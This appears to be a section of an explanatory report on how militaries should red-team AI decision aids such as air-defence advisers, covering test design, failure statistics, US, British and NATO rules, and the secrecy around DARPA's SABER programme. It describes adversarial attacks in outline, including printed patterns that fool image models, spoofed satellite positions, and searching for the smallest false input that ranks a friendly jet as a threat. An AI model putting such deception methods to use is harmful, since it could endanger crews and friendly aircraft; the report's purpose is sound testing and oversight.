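A test of an air-defence system should count the armed drones that get through, the interceptors wasted, the friendly aircraft engaged, and the seconds lost before a correct decision, because model accuracy can fall without affecting these outcomes or hold steady while they get worse. In an invented trial, a crew normally stops 36 of 40 drones. A printed pattern halves the image model's accuracy, but the crew still stops 36 because the radar keeps tracking the drones. False satellite signals then give vehicle B a wrong position, and the crew stops only 28, although the image model is as accurate as usual.

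Testers need comparison runs to interpret such numbers. Some runs should have no attack, some an ordinary fault, and some a crude version of the same attack, such as a random pattern instead of a computed one. Testers need the crude version to tell whether the enemy must know anything about AI, and the fault to tell whether the crew recognises deception or just distrusts the system whenever something looks odd.

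The attacker in a test must be free to change methods after a failure. NIST makes this point about AI security tests in general, since real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. The red team also needs the right goal. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, quotes a warning that red teams tend to make attacks efficient without thinking enough about their real-world impact. It proposes that they look for the attacks that make the whole system behave most harmfully. For an adviser, that might mean searching for the smallest false input that puts a friendly jet at the top of the list.

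The test should also let defenders respond, so that it measures how long they take to notice an attack and recover. SABER only partly does this. DARPA plans to share its findings with the teams that supply the vehicles, but the programme does not include improving their defences, and the red team will not interact with them during the assessments.

The test should cover the whole chain, from the scene in front of the sensors to the crew's decision. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that security work has focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. An air-defence trial also needs an ordinary crew that does not know which runs contain an attack. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) relays early findings from a two-week US Air Force trial of AI battle-management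 tools in May, in which decisions became significantly faster. Measuring the crew's speed is not enough, because a deceived crew can also decide quickly.

Field trials alone can't rule out rare errors. After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred clean runs would lower that limit to 1%. Showing that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000 for a threat, roughly the Patriot's error rate in 2003, would take about 60,000 clean runs. Testers therefore need simulation to get enough runs, and field trials to check that the simulation is realistic. Even then, the calculation assumes that conditions arise by chance, so it doesn't cover an enemy who looks for conditions in which the system fails.

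### What the rules require

American rules come closest to requiring such tests. The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. This includes software within a weapon system that tracks or prioritises targets while a person decides whether to fire. It is less clear whether the directive covers an advisory system that is separate from any weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

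That text may have changed already or may change soon. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending that summer.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, not only weapons. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to establish whether equipment is fit for typical military users, so the crew belongs in the test. Guidebooks such as the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) give more detailed advice. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that manuals state what testers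 must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

In practice, each programme's test plan largely determines which deceptions the red team tries, how much time and access it gets, and how soon it tests again after a software update. The Pentagon's ability to do this testing has also lagged behind its rules. In March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, Bastian told potential bidders that the Pentagon had no adequate tools or test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying the teams.

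Britain's main rulebook for defence AI is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It makes defence teams responsible for showing that their AI is safe, robust and secure throughout its life, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. It appears to leave the choice of tests largely to those teams and does not set a standard exercise with live deception.

NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits members to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI within its intended uses. The commitment is political and relies on NATO or national certification procedures. Two allies could both meet it with very different tests and then connect their systems over the same data link.

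### What secrecy hides

Outsiders will probably see only part of SABER's findings. Participants in its exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. RAND restricted its work on intercepted signals to voice recordings partly to keep the report unclassified. Armed forces have good reason to withhold details of a successful attack on equipment in service, because an enemy could use them before every vehicle was fixed.

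The absence of a public success is therefore weak evidence either way about whether an attack works in the field, since a classified programme may have found that it works or that it does not. Manufacturers can announce good results and leave out bad ones. The public cannot know the success rates against particular systems, whether developers fixed the weaknesses that testers found, or how often enemies have already tried.

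A defence ministry could disclose some facts about its testing without giving an enemy much help. It could say whether an independent red team had tested an AI adviser, which broad kinds of deception the team tried, whether an ordinary crew took part, and whether the team repeated the test after the last major update. Legislators and auditors with security clearances could check the detailed results.
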